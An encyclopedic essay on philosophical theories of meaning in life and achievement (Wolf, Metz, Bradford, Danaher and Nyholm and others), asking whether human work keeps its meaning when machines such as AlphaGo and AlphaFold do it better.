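# Does a meaningful life require being needed? Philosophers of meaning and achievement on AI

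## Two theories of meaning in life: Wolf and Metz, 2007 to 2013

Meaning in life is a topic in moral philosophy that concerns what makes an individual person's life meaningful. Most philosophers who work on it set aside the older question of whether human existence as a whole has a purpose. The topic became a separate field in the English-speaking world only from about the 1960s. Since 2019, several authors have applied its theories to automation. They ask whether human lives would lose meaning if nobody needed what people do because machines did all of it better.

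The answer depends on what "being needed" means. A person is useful if she meets someone's need or want, even if someone or something else could have met it. A supermarket cashier is useful, although the colleague at the next till could have served the same customers just as well. A person is indispensable if, without her, the need would go unmet or be met less well, as with the only doctor in a remote valley. A person is needed as a particular person if others want her and would not accept an equally able substitute. A girl who wakes from a nightmare and calls for her father wants him, even if another adult could comfort her as well. If better machines arrived in the valley, the doctor would immediately stop being indispensable, but she would stay useful for as long as patients consulted her, and the girl would still want her father.

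In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, a pair of lectures at Princeton, the American philosopher Susan Wolf (2007) argued that a life can be good in a way that reduces to neither happiness nor morality. Wolf (2010), the book of the same title, includes the lectures, four commentaries and her reply, and illustrates the point with examples from family life. She visits her irritable brother in a drab hospital room when he is in pain, and she stays up all night sewing her daughter a butterfly costume. She does not believe that these things make her better off or that duty demands them. She does them out of love, and she thinks that acting on such "reasons of love" is at the core of a meaningful life.

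### Fitting fulfilment

Wolf develops her theory by combining two pieces of popular advice. One is to find your passion and pursue it. The other is to get involved in something larger than yourself. She thinks each is incomplete without the other.

Wolf tests the first with the case of Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone uphill forever. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined that the gods took pity on him and injected him with a substance that made him love stone-rolling more than anything else. Taylor thought Sisyphus would then have a good life. Wolf, who calls him Sisyphus Fulfilled, disagrees because nothing comes of his efforts, however he feels about them. She thinks the drug has either deluded him into seeing something in stone-rolling that is not there or dulled his mind so that he no longer notices the futility. She has similar doubts about a woman whose life centers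 on her pet goldfish and a man who lives to copy *War and Peace* by hand.

Wolf has to clarify the phrase "larger than oneself" in the other piece of advice before she can test it. The phrase can't refer to physical size, since Sisyphus's rock may be very large, or to greater importance, since a person who cares for one disabled partner is serving someone no more important than herself. Wolf therefore reads it as "having a value whose source lies outside oneself". Contact with such value is not enough for meaning. Suppose Sisyphus's stone-rolling scares off vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby village, but he neither knows nor cares. If nothing else would have kept the birds away, he is indispensable to the villagers, yet Wolf sees no more meaning in his life than before. Being needed as a particular person does not guarantee meaning either. Wolf's alienated housewife may love a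 family that presumably wants her and nobody else, and still find her days empty. Wolf thinks an important good is missing from that life, though she would not call it utterly meaningless.

Wolf therefore proposes a theory she calls fitting fulfilment, in which meaning arises "when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness" and the person can do something about it. She must create, protect, promote or honour the thing she loves, not just admire it from a distance.

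Wolf draws on human psychology to explain why the value has to lie partly outside oneself. People can look at their own lives as if from outside, they want to think well of what they see, and they do not want to be alone. Someone whose projects have independent value is doing something that others could appreciate, even if nobody does so yet, which is how a scorned artist or a lonely inventor keeps going. This wish for a life whose worth others can recognise differs from a wish to be needed, because an observer who wanted nothing from the person could satisfy it.

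The weak point of the theory is its notion of objective value. Wolf says she has no satisfactory account of it, only the conviction that a person can be wrong about what is worthwhile. Two of her commentators, the philosopher Nomy Arpaly and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, would drop the notion. They point out that ordinary adults do not find lasting fulfilment in keeping goldfish. If they are right, whether people can flourish when nobody needs their work is an empirical question that Wolf's theory could not settle in advance.

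### Usefulness, and goods that benefit nobody

Wolf does give usefulness some weight. When she asks what the goldfish lover and the others lack, she notices that many of their activities are useless, and infers that useful activities are "to that extent better candidates" for giving meaning. Many of their activities are also mechanical, so she adds that a project becomes more suitable as it grows more challenging and develops a person's powers (difficulty is also central to Gwen Bradford's later account of achievement). But she also counts making art, adding to knowledge and preserving a beautiful place as suitable, even where these don't obviously improve human or animal welfare. She includes efforts at excellence too, such as those of a runner, a cellist, a cabinetmaker and a pastry chef.

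Usefulness therefore counts in an activity's favour, but meaning does not require it, and it is not clearly enough to give an activity meaning. Wolf asks whether it would help if a spectator enjoyed watching Sisyphus, or if all the neighbours cared deeply about the goldfish. She finds it puzzling that this should make much difference, but leaves the question open. The Tolstoy copier is an example of why usefulness may not be enough. Another copy of a masterpiece may be worth something, but libraries and bookshops already have plenty, so the gain is too small for the time he spends.

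Wolf (2010), in *Good-for-nothings*, her presidential address to the Eastern Division of the American Philosophical Association, also asks whether everything valuable must benefit someone. She distinguishes two senses in which a thing can be good for a person. In the Ordinary Sense, a dermatologist is good for the patients whose eczema she treats. In the Robust Sense, she is good for them only if they would have been worse off without her, and they probably would not have been, since plenty of competent doctors want to enter dermatology. These senses correspond closely to being useful and being indispensable. Wolf thinks the patients still have reason to be grateful and the dermatologist has reason to be proud, but that a medical student who wants to make the world better has reason to choose a specialty or a place that is short of doctors.

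Her main example is Gerrit Dou, a seventeenth-century Dutch painter. If Dou had become a chemist, art lovers would have found other paintings from the period that taught and pleased them as much. So his work is not good for anyone in the Robust Sense, yet Wolf thinks it would have been a great shame if he had never painted, because the quality of his paintings makes them worth treasuring. She supports this by comparing two novels. If a book's value lay in the benefit it gives, *The Da Vinci Code* might well outrank *Middlemarch*, because readers seem to enjoy it more. A defender of benefit can reply that *Middlemarch* improves its readers in other ways. Wolf answers that the defender can't explain why subtle characters and insight into society count as improvement without already assuming that they are good, so their goodness explains why we benefit from them.

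Wolf qualifies this claim by adding that art has no value without beings able to appreciate it, and that a great painting in a vault that will self-destruct if anyone tampers with it would not be worth saving. She also admits that she cannot say what makes beauty or knowledge good apart from benefit. Her argument is therefore stronger as a challenge to the assumption that all value is benefit than as a theory to replace it. Wolf also observes that there is already more great art than anyone can take in during a lifetime. Most good painters, novelists and philosophers were dispensable long before any machine could do their work. If that did not make their work worthless, a machine that adds to the surplus does not obviously do so either.

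### The scientist who came second

One of Wolf's own cases seems to count against all this. It comes from her 2007 essay "The Meanings of Lives", whose argument MIT OpenCourseWare's course handout *Wolf on the Meaning of Life* outlines. Wolf works backwards from lives that seem meaningless to a definition of a meaningful one. The Blob spends his days in front of the television with a beer. The Useless are busy with nothing of worth, like the farmer who buys land to grow corn to feed pigs to buy more land. The Bankrupt have worthwhile projects that come to nothing. One of them is a scientist whose life's work becomes useless when someone else announces the same breakthrough weeks before she would have reached it. Wolf's definition excludes them all, because it requires a meaningful life to be "actively and at least somewhat successfully engaged" in projects of positive value.

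Another of the bankrupt lives suggests that the scientist's life falls short because her project failed, not because the world turned out not to need her. In that case, a man has devoted himself to a relationship that proves to be a fraud. His project failed too, although nobody did his work before him or better.

Suppose instead that the scientist announces first, and that the rival laboratory would have had the result three weeks later. By Wolf's definition she has now succeeded, yet she is barely more indispensable than before, since without her the world would have waited only three weeks. If meaning required indispensability, the winner of a close race would be almost as bankrupt as the loser, which is not what Wolf's definition implies. The loser failed because a discovery happens only once, so her project could succeed only if nobody had completed it before her. (According to *Is the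 desire for a meaningful life a selfless desire?*, Wolf cannot explain why the scientist should mind who completes it.) This condition is much weaker than indispensability. The scientist can still succeed when a machine could have found the result, as long as it has not already done so.

Finding a cure even three weeks earlier may count for something. In a note to her address, Wolf considers a cure that someone else would have found a few months later. Finding it sooner means that some additional patients recover, and it frees the other researchers to work on the next disease.

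John Koethe, a poet and philosopher who comments on the lectures in Wolf's book, notices an ambiguity about how much success a meaningful life needs. A project of objective value may be one of a valuable kind, such as painting, or one that succeeds. He thinks that Wolf means the latter, which he points out is awkward for ambitious art. The scientist who loses the race at least knows what winning would have been, but an artist may not know what would count as success. In 1908 Picasso gave a dinner for the painter Henri Rousseau, now a canonical modernist, and some historians have read it as an elaborate joke at Rousseau's expense. Koethe argues that Rousseau had no reliable way to tell whether he had achieved something or was deluded.

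Wolf accepts that success matters and that such artists must live with the uncertainty. But a scientist whose results a colleague has superseded may feel that she has wasted her life, and Wolf thinks this is too harsh. The work failed as an attempt to discover protein X, but it kept some of its value as scientific research, a description the scientist would also accept. She trained students and helped colleagues, and patience and intellectual honesty arguably have value in themselves. Another commentator, Robert Adams, goes further and holds that a failed project can give a life meaning of the greatest value. His example is Claus von Stauffenberg, who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944 and failed. Wolf agrees about Stauffenberg, but notes that the plot did achieve one of his aims, which was to show the world that some Germans had resisted.

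Koethe's point implies, though he does not say so, that mathematicians and scientists are in one respect more exposed to competition from fast machines than artists are. Ambitious art has no agreed end point, so nobody can reach it first. A rival can publish the structure of a protein before a scientist does, but it is hard to say what it would mean to publish a poet's next poem before the poet does.

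A mathematician who spends a year proving a theorem that a machine proved last spring could resemble either the Tolstoy copier or the cellist. If she transcribes the machine's proof line by line, she is like the copier, because the work is mechanical and the product is already available. If she finds her own way to the result, she is more like the cellist. A cellist who plays a Bach suite adds nothing to the stock of suites, but Wolf counts the effort as worthwhile because of the excellence it involves. The mathematician likewise exercises hard-won abilities, and she ends up understanding something. If she set out to understand the theorem, she has succeeded, but if she set out to be first and learned of the machine's proof only at the end, she is like the bankrupt scientist.

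The cellist also belongs to a practice with teachers, audiences and standards, and Wolf treats such practices as a source of value in her reply to Haidt and Arpaly. She says there is nothing especially valuable about people trying to throw a ball through a hoop, yet basketball has become an occasion for skill, friendship and shared enthusiasm. Human theorem-proving could acquire value in the same way after machines had taken over discovery. Wolf offers intuitions, but no rule, for judging whether that value would be in proportion to a whole working life spent on it.

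### Metz's fundamentality theory

In *Meaning in Life* (2013), Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher based in South Africa, also treats meaning as something that individual lives have to varying degrees, that is desirable for its own sake, and that differs from happiness and moral goodness. He looks for a single principle behind the good, the true and the beautiful. He proposes that a life is more meaningful the more a person uses her reason in ways that orient it positively towards fundamental conditions of human existence. He called this theory "now the one to beat".

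Matheson (2015), in *Fundamentality and Extradimensional Final Value*, explains Metz's terms. "Reason" covers every facet of intelligence that is characteristic of human beings and that even chimpanzees lack, including emotions and desires that depend on judgement. A "fundamental condition" is a general feature of human personhood, human social life or the human environment that is largely responsible for many other features. The disposition to care for human beings as such qualifies, but the disposition to care for one's own best friend presumably does not. Matheson adds that Metz must mean conditions that are good, or at least not bad, since otherwise a person could gain great meaning by promoting selfishness or violence.

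Metz's examples illustrate the formula. Nelson Mandela's politics concerned people's ability to direct their own lives. Einstein's physics concerned space and time, on which everything in the human environment depends. Dostoyevsky's novels dwell on guilt, love and death, which shape much else in human experience. The father whose daughter calls for him in the night fits less easily. On this theory, his care has meaning so far as it engages something general, such as her capacity to become a person in her own right, and her wanting him in particular is not part of the explanation. Wolf's account of reasons of love can more easily include her wanting him.

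James Tartaglia (2015), in *Metz's Quest for the Holy Grail*, objects that Metz has answered the wrong question. He argues that to ask for the meaning of life is to ask whether human life as such has a place in some wider context of meaning, whereas Metz offers a theory of "social meaning", which people build up within their lives together. Metz's book partly answers this objection by saying that people who ask what the point of it all is often have a deeper concern about how an individual's existence can be significant. Tartaglia replies that the question about life as a whole is the deeper one. This dispute matters little for the effects of automation, because the worry about not being needed concerns individual lives among other people. Tartaglia's charge that Metz's results are culturally specific is more damaging here. Metz relies heavily on intuition and recent English-language philosophy,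 and a tradition that prized service to one's household above discovery might have produced different exemplars and a different formula.

It is unclear whether Metz's theory requires a person's reasoning to achieve anything or only to be pointed in the right direction. His formula refers to orientation, not results, and he offers it as an alternative to theories that measure meaning by the good a life produces. Matheson interprets the orientation as promoting or protecting the fundamental conditions, which sounds closer to requiring results. That interpretation fits Mandela, but it cannot be literally right for Einstein, since physicists do not promote or protect the existence of space and time. In the case of knowledge, understanding the condition has to be enough. The people used as examples do not settle the question, because they all succeeded.

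On either reading, the formula does not compare what a person did with what others could have done, so her contribution is no less meaningful if a machine could have made it. Someone who works her way to an understanding of relativity is still directing her reason at space and time, even if a machine reached that understanding first.

This is reassuring, perhaps too reassuring, because it makes it hard to say what Einstein had that a very good student of relativity lacks. Metz can reply that Einstein used his reason much more intensely. Many people would add that he was first. Matheson, drawing on Taylor, argues that value is worth more when nobody, or almost nobody, has realised it before, so the first person to prove an interesting theorem does something better than someone who proves it after many others. If that kind of originality adds meaning, machines that publish first will take some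 of that meaning away. *The Ordinary Meaningful Life* defends a position on which that loss might not matter. It accepts that a meaningful life needs valuable projects and relationships, but holds that life gains no further meaning when these are especially important.

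## Bradford's theory of achievement, tested by machines that outperform people: 2013 to 2023

Wolf thought that difficulty makes a project more suitable for giving a life meaning. The philosopher Gwen Bradford made difficulty central to her theory of achievement. Achievement is a narrower subject than meaning in life, but the two overlap because many people find meaning in what they have achieved. Bradford also thinks that an achievement can be valuable when nobody needs the result. She explained where this value comes from in her article *The Value of Achievements* (2012; in print 2013) and set out the whole theory in her book *Achievement* (2015).

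### What counts as an achievement

According to Bradford, every achievement consists of a process that ends in a product. The product may be a separate thing, such as a novel, or the activity itself, such as playing a piece of music. The product need not be worth anything. As Bradford points out in *Featured Philosop-her*, a short post about the book, being on top of a mountain has no value in itself, yet the first ascent of Everest was a great achievement. An acorn's growth into an oak is also a process that ends in a product but isn't an achievement, so Bradford adds two conditions.

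One of Bradford's conditions for achievement is that the process must be difficult for the person who carries it out. Tying shoelaces is no achievement for most adults, but in Bradford's example it is one for Jim, who has only one arm. She equates difficulty with effort, not complexity. A conversation in one's native language is very complex but takes hardly any effort, while holding a heavy rock overhead for a few minutes is simple but hard. She counts only effort above a certain intensity because otherwise, as von Kriegstein (2016) explains in *Review of Gwen Bradford*, a long enough stretch of easy activity would come out as more difficult than an hour of extreme exertion. The total effort an achievement requires also varies with the kind of activity, so a board game can qualify with less effort than a marathon.

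The other condition is competent causation, which requires a person to bring about the product through her own efforts and with enough understanding of what she is doing. Hassan (2015), in *Gwen Bradford, Achievement*, gives the example of an archer who attempts a very hard shot and shoots badly, but the wind carries the arrow onto the bull's-eye. Bradford explains competence roughly as having enough justified true beliefs about how one's actions cause the result. The archer's beliefs about the arrow's path were false, so hitting the target was not an achievement. An achievement can still involve luck. The development of penicillin involved plenty of luck, but the scientists were also competent enough to deserve the credit.

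### Why difficulty might be good in itself

Bradford argues that the value of an achievement depends on more than the value of its product. If only the product mattered, a helicopter ride to the summit of Everest would be as good as the climb. She also compares two novelists. Smith writes a novel with the usual frustrations. Jones writes an equally good one although his house burns down, his dog dies, his wife leaves him and he suffers from depression. Bradford thinks Jones has achieved more, and since the novels are equally good, the difference must lie in the process.

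Bradford explains the difference with perfectionism, the theory that exercising characteristic human capacities well is good in itself. Nearly all perfectionists count reason among these capacities. She adds the will, which people exercise whenever they make an effort. Difficult activity exercises the will, and competent activity exercises reason. She thinks exercising both in a single process adds further value. She calls all this the essential value of an achievement, because every achievement has it. A valuable product, such as a cure for a disease, increases the overall value but not the essential value.

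She sees some evidence in hobbies that people already think this way. People bake bread and brew beer at home when they could easily buy better.

### A theorem proved a second time

On Bradford's account, almost all the essential value survives for the mathematician who spends a year on a theorem that a machine has already proved, provided she works without the machine's proof or any other help. She has to concentrate as hard and reason as competently as if the machine had never existed. She may need slightly less effort than a pioneer, because she knows from the start that the theorem is true and doesn't spend months looking for a counterexample.

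She loses most of the value of the product. Any engineers or other mathematicians who were waiting for the result already have it. She still learns why the theorem is true from her proof, and it may show her colleagues a different way to prove it, but it adds much less to human knowledge than a first proof would. Like Wolf's scientist, who was beaten to a discovery, she cannot be first, though Bradford can still count the proof as an achievement.

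The essential value therefore does not require the mathematician to be useful or indispensable. It does not follow that she should spend her year this way. Bradford thinks that washing all your clothes with a washboard is difficult enough to be an achievement, but that people have more valuable achievements to pursue. A mathematician used to have the same reason not to prove known theorems again, since she could work on an open problem and add to knowledge as well. If machines solve the open problems first, that reason becomes much weaker.

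Bradford's most doubtful premise is that effort adds value wherever it comes from. Hassan distinguishes difficulty that belongs to a task from difficulty that only obstructs it. Weightlifters make their sport harder by adding weight to the bar, but nobody would admire them more for numbing their fingers. A critic could say that a mathematician who refuses to use a machine also adds difficulty that doesn't belong to the task. The best reply is that she struggles with the theorem itself, just as a climber who refuses a helicopter struggles with the mountain. Her case is stronger in this respect than that of Jones, whose burnt house has nothing to do with writing novels.

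Bradford's way of comparing people is harder to defend. Von Kriegstein objects that if effort determines how great an achievement is, winning an Olympic gold medal was no greater an achievement for Michael Phelps than swimming a mile is for a third-grader who tries equally hard. Bradford can say that Phelps's swim would have been a remarkable achievement for most other people, but that does not make it one for him. Machines that outperform people pose little threat to her theory partly because it gives so little weight to whether one person does better than another.

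### Two rival accounts

In *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2018), Hirji argues that Bradford relies too heavily on the will. In one case, adapted from Virginia Woolf, William and Judith are equally gifted siblings in Elizabethan England. William gets an education and the freedom to write, and he produces classics. Judith has to do housework and marry against her will, and she writes middling sonnets on scraps of paper. If Judith struggles more, her sonnets have more essential value on Bradford's account than William's classics, and more than the better poems she would have written with his advantages. Hirji finds this an odd result for a perfectionist, since Judith's circumstances prevented her from developing her talent. Bradford can reply that William's poems have more overall value, and that our intuitions don't reliably separate this from essential value.

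Hirji's other main case is a violinist who has trained so well that he plays a very hard piece without strain. Bradford says that the performance is not an achievement for him, although acquiring the skill may have been. Hirji answers that if the violinist had injured his wrist just before the concert, he would have achieved less, despite the same training.

Hirji keeps Bradford's requirements of a process, a product and competence, but replaces difficulty with the condition that the activity "tests the limit of an agent's perfectionist capacity". These capacities probably include practical and theoretical reason, creativity, physical ability and the will. On this account, Judith's sonnets are an impressive achievement of will but a modest one of creativity.

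If the mathematician is so skilled that her proof comes easily, Bradford would give it little or no essential value. Hirji would count it as an achievement of theoretical reason, provided it was close to the best she could do. It is less clear whether it is also a full achievement of creativity. Hirji thinks that people fully express some capacities only by making something good, so a scientist whose jealous colleague contaminates her samples cannot fully express her ability. The machine's proof does not make the mathematician's proof worse, but if creativity at its fullest means finding what nobody has found before, it prevents her from fully expressing her creativity, just as the contamination prevents the scientist from fully expressing her ability. Hirji's examples depend more on quality than on novelty, which favours counting the mathematician's proof as a full achievement of creativity.

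Hirji leaves the list of capacities unfinished. This is the account's most vulnerable point, because with a long enough list almost any talent would count. The best reply is that our judgements about which activities are achievements should help settle what belongs on the list.

Dunkle (2019), in *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value*, agrees with Bradford that difficulty makes achievements valuable, but measures difficulty by competitors' effort. An achievement is greater the more effort the average competitor would need to match it, compared with the effort needed for an ordinary performance of the same kind. The violinist's concert therefore fully counts as an achievement, even though he finds it easy. Dunkle also drops the requirement of competence, so even Hassan's archer may have achieved something if most archers would have had to work hard to make that shot.

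Machines do not seem to be competitors on this account, because Dunkle compares "actual persons (living or historical)" and, for convenience, measures effort by how it feels. Suppose human mathematicians would need, on average, 100 units of effort to prove the theorem and 60 to prove an ordinary one, a margin of 40. If machines that make no effort were included and made up nine in ten competitors, the averages would fall to 10 and 6, and the margin to 4. The mathematician's achievement would lose nine-tenths of its value, although neither she nor the theorem had changed.

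That is a good reason to leave machines out, but Dunkle needs a principle for doing so. Dunkle's treatment of Django Reinhardt, a jazz guitarist who lost the use of two fingers on his fretting hand, supports both excluding machines and including them. Dunkle thinks that relearning the guitar after the injury was a different activity from learning it with four fingers, so the two can't be compared directly. Perhaps people and machines likewise do different things when they look for proofs. But Dunkle compares Reinhardt's music directly with everyone else's, on the grounds that its difficulty did not depend on who was playing. By the same reasoning, it should not matter whether a person or a machine proves a theorem. Dunkle's best reply is probably that an average of efforts should include only beings that make an effort.

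Even then, machines make a difference, because the human competitors can use them. If other mathematicians can get a proof by asking a machine, they can match it with almost no effort. One of Dunkle's examples is a writer who injects capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, under his skin before writing an essay. The pain does not make the essay a greater achievement, because other writers do not work that way. Yet the arbitrary rules of baseball do make hitting a double an achievement, because all the players follow them. A mathematician who works unaided while all her colleagues use machines is like the writer, but if they all agree to work unaided, she is like the baseball player. So the value of her proof depends on what other mathematicians do on Dunkle's account, but not on Bradford's.

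Bradford and Dunkle also disagree about a utopia Bradford imagines, in which people can get everything they need at the touch of a button and cure boredom with a pill. Bradford expects that these people would still look for challenges, and infers that difficulty is worth choosing for its own sake. Dunkle thinks they would look for ways to compete, even if only with their former selves.

### Lee Sedol and AlphaGo

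In March 2016 the Go player Lee Sedol, then one of the best in the world, lost 4–1 in Seoul to AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind. Tens of millions of people watched live, according to Paul Taylor's *The Concept of ‘Cat Face’* (2016). Lee retired from professional Go in 2019, explaining that even if he became the number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". He may also have retired because of the politics of Korean Go.

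*Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence* (Karlan, 2023) asks whether Lee's complaint was justified. Karlan accepts that being the best Go player of all is worth something, and that AlphaGo put it out of human reach, but thinks it is worth very little compared with playing well. If the universe contained only five Go players, all untalented, one of them might be the greatest of all time and still have little to be proud of. If two superb players met repeatedly and one always won by a tiny margin, nearly all the value would lie in the games they played. Karlan adds that a fighter jet can outpace the sprinter Usain Bolt without making Bolt's running any less of an achievement.

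The comparison with the jet is the weakest part of this argument. A jet does not run, but AlphaGo played the same game as Lee under the same rules. Karlan treats the two cases alike because AlphaGo did not seem to be an agent. It did not find Go difficult, and it probably had no beliefs or reasons. Karlan wrote in 2023 that almost everyone agreed that the machine-learning systems of the time lacked most of what agency requires. Because the argument depends on this, it could fail as machines change.

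Karlan has a better argument that does not depend on it. Perfectionists value capacities that are characteristic of human beings, whether or not other beings have them too. If we discovered aliens who exercised their wills just as we do, it would be no less good for us to exercise ours, and the same is true when a machine plays Go better than we do.

Kieval (2023), in *Artificial achievements*, took the opposite view, arguing that AlphaGo's victory over Lee had all the essential features of an achievement on Bradford's definition, and that the achievement belonged to the program itself. This is awkward for Bradford, who holds that every achievement has essential value but explains that value by the exercise of human capacities. AlphaGo's victory might then be an achievement with no value.

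Bradford could reply that AlphaGo made no effort. As Karlan notes, such programs can play millions of games in the time a person needs for tens or hundreds. But Bradford never defines effort, and von Kriegstein points out that people absorbed in a task can work extremely hard without having to force themselves. If effort doesn't require inner struggle, a defender of Kieval could say that heavy computation counts as effort. Bradford, however, values effort because it exercises the will, so she has less reason to value it the further the word is stretched to cover computation.

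Bradford could concede that AlphaGo achieved something but hold that achievements have essential value only when they exercise the will and reason of beings like us. She would then have to give up the claim that all achievements have essential value. Or she could extend perfectionism to any being with a will and reason, in which case some future machine's achievements might be valuable too. Either way, the mathematician's proof is worth as much as before. Kieval's argument is therefore a bigger problem for Bradford's general theory than for the value of human achievements.

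### When people stop trying

Karlan also considers whether help from machines will make achievements too easy, a worry related to what John Danaher and Sven Nyholm call the achievement gap. Karlan replies that most human skills are still far from their limits, so people with better training will attempt harder things. Chess supports this reply. By the time Karlan wrote, computers had outplayed the best humans for more than twenty years, yet the game was more popular than ever and players had adopted new openings from the machines. The reply is less convincing where a machine does the whole task and leaves people with nothing harder to attempt.

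Karlan thinks the more serious danger is that people will stop doing the activity, as Lee did. Those who carry on may also face unfair competition if only the rich can afford to train with the best machines. This concern depends on the machines staying expensive, and Karlan admits that chess websites already offer strong engines to anyone. In 2023 Karlan doubted that machines for Go and scientific research would become as widely available, but this was a forecast about business and computing costs rather than a claim about the nature of achievement.

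People may also stop because nobody will pay them to continue. Working out how a protein folds used to take great skill and ingenuity, and university departments employed people who could do it because biologists needed the answers. DeepMind's AlphaFold program then learned to predict the structures accurately. Karlan thinks the skill may still be worth learning, but expects it to become a kind of game that scientific institutions will not fund. On Bradford's theory, the mathematician's year of work keeps its essential value when nobody needs the proof, but she still needs an income that year, and universities may be less willing to pay her salary if a machine can supply the theorems.

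## The dispute over achievement in automated work, from 2019

On Bradford's theory, the mathematician can lose her salary and keep her achievement. In 2021 the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm raised the possibility that people could keep their salaries while automation takes away what they could achieve at work. They call this loss an achievement gap. Like Wolf, they think that meaning requires both personal engagement and objective value. For paid work, they think this means a job is meaningful if the workplace produces something valuable, the worker's own tasks are valuable, and she can see that they are.

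Their argument has four steps:

1. Achievement is a key part of what makes work meaningful.
2. How much a person achieves depends on four conditions: the value of the output, her causal contribution to it, the cost of her commitment, and whether she acted voluntarily.
3. Automation tends to lower the value of what workers produce, shrink their causal contribution and reduce what the work costs them.
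4. Automation therefore tends to make work less meaningful, even for people who keep their jobs.

Danaher and Nyholm treat the four conditions as matters of degree and weigh them together. A more valuable output makes for a greater achievement, but an output need not be valuable to count. They call Lee Sedol's eighteen world titles achievements, although they regard the results as neither good nor bad. The causal contribution condition excludes luck. A lottery winner helped cause her wealth by buying the ticket, but she did not achieve it. The cost condition covers time, attention and stress as well as effort, so a professional who finishes a marathon with less strain than a beginner may still have put more into it through years of training. Voluntariness also affects credit. Someone who gives away a fortune at gunpoint deserves less than a willing donor, though an amateur who runs a marathon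 at gunpoint has still achieved something.

If a machine replaces a worker entirely, she loses every achievement the job offered. Danaher and Nyholm are more interested in people who stay on and work with machines. Some maintain the machines, like a touring musician's road crew, who make the concert possible but do not perform it. Others follow a machine's instructions, like warehouse workers who walk a route planned by an algorithm. Supervisors keep the most achievement, since engineers can claim credit for designing a car that robots build. But even supervisors lose some of it when the machine chooses its actions without their direction. AlphaGo's designers, for example, did not find the moves that beat Lee Sedol. A job can also come to require more effort, as when Uber drivers have to work longer hours to earn a decent wage, but Danaher and Nyholm argue that extra effort spent on less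 valuable tasks does not restore the achievement.

This argument does not depend on workers being indispensable. The concert may depend entirely on the road crew, yet Danaher and Nyholm think the crew's work is less valuable than the musician's. And a surgeon still causes her patient's recovery even if a robot could have operated equally well. On their account, an achievement gap opens when a machine does the work, not when it becomes able to, although a hospital may start using robots soon after they can do a surgeon's work.

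The term "achievement gap" echoes "responsibility gap", where a machine does harm and nobody had enough knowledge of it or control over it to deserve the blame. If a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, the manufacturer may have been unable to predict what it would do and the passenger unable to stop it. An achievement gap is meant to be the positive counterpart, where something good happens and nobody deserves the praise. Nyholm and Rüther (2023), in *Meaning in Life in AI Ethics*, extend the parallel to meaning in general. When AI takes over tasks that gave people's lives meaning, some of that meaning may disappear unless those people find something else meaningful to do.

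Danaher and Nyholm sketch four responses, each with a difficulty. Employers could promote other sources of meaning, such as skill, autonomy and good colleagues, but these may mean little to someone who only staples paper. They could keep a place for human handiwork, for example by letting workers carve their own designs into factory-made furniture, but only if customers want it. People could take more pride in what their team achieves, but then each person's task has to feel essential, meaning a necessary part of a set of causes that together produced the result. (This is weaker than being indispensable. A stagehand's work can be necessary to the way this crew staged the concert even if another crew was ready to step in.) Or people could look for achievements outside work, in sport, art or family projects, as long as machines do not take over there too.

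### Achievement and praise

Daniel Tigard (2021) largely accepts this account of how automation threatens achievement, and supports the four responses, but denies that achievement gaps exist. Tigard thinks that comparing achievement with responsibility confuses an achievement with the praise for it. To hold someone responsible is to respond to what she did, for example with praise or blame, whereas an achievement is one of the things people respond to.

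A true counterpart of a responsibility gap would be a case in which it seems right to praise someone for a result, but nobody deserves the praise. Tigard thinks that nobody can hold both judgements at once. Suppose a friend's birthday message touches you, and you then learn that her calendar sent it automatically. You stop believing that thanks are due, so you don't wonder who deserves them. Likewise, people who learn that a factory runs itself will stop looking for a worker to praise.

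Danaher and Nyholm could drop the comparison without weakening their argument much, since none of its four steps mentions responsibility. They could also point out that Tigard's reasoning applies to blame. Once we learn that nobody could have foreseen or prevented a crash, we may stop thinking anyone deserves blame for it. Tigard would probably welcome this, having argued elsewhere that there are no responsibility gaps either.

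Tigard is less convincing on who suffers. He argues that victims of an accident may want an apology or compensation, whereas having nobody to praise hardly hurts anyone. He adds that if displaced workers do not deserve praise for the result, missing out on it cannot really have harmed them. But a chess player wrongly excluded from a tournament does not deserve the trophy either, and she has still lost the chance to win it. Danaher and Nyholm are worried about this kind of loss.

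### Work that nobody can finish

W. Jared Parmer (2023) rejects the first step of the argument, that achievements make work especially meaningful, a view Parmer calls achievementism. An achievement has to end in a result, so only activities that people can complete qualify. Walking to the shop after a serious injury or nursing a partner back to health may be an achievement, but nobody can complete the activity of strolling or of caring for a partner. Much of the most meaningful work, such as nursing, teaching and research, has no end point either, so in Parmer's view nobody can achieve it.

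Parmer calls an activity of this kind a practice if people also revise its standards while doing it. Someone who masters the fixed rules and techniques of sudoku can only keep applying them. But a philosopher who tries to think of new counterexamples to a theory may discover that the dispute does not depend on counterexamples, and set herself a better goal. Practices therefore do not run out of meaning. Parmer thinks practices also explain why finished tasks are meaningful. Healing a patient is meaningful because it is part of caring for people, not the other way round.

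Parmer concludes that automation threatens only work whose steps someone has already defined. A care robot could replace a nurse, but it would not do her work, because it would not care about anyone. The people most at risk pursue goals that others have set and have no say in revising them. Parmer thinks that their access to meaningful work is already precarious, and that more control over their jobs would help them more than preventing automation would.

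Danaher and Nyholm can accept much of this, since they call achievement only one source of meaning in work. They can also doubt that the explanation runs in only one direction. If a nurse never helped her patients recover or eased their pain or fear, it is hard to see what would be left of her practice.

Later events have also undermined Parmer's claim about what machines can do. Nobody can define in advance the steps that lead to an unknown proof. Yet in November 2026, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI proof of a conjecture that had occupied complexity theorists since the late 1970s. Parmer could reply that deciding which problems are worth solving, unlike solving a stated problem, is not a task that someone can complete, but this would protect far fewer people than the original claim.

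### Gaps, spread and swaps

Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, accepts Danaher and Nyholm's theory of meaningful work but asks what it implies for work as a whole. Scripter accepts the weak version of their thesis, that automation removes some opportunities for achievement, but argues that the strong version, that it removes more than it creates, depends on an economic forecast that Danaher and Nyholm do not defend.

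Automation can create opportunities through what Scripter calls achievement spread. If software makes every doctor as good at diagnosing cancer as the best specialists, the specialists lose their edge, but a doctor in rural West Virginia can save patients she would previously have lost. In an achievement swap, a machine takes over one task and frees people for others. An economist told Scripter that statistical software had replaced laborious calculations with conceptual work that was still difficult but more enjoyable. Cash machines also gave bank tellers more time to advise customers.

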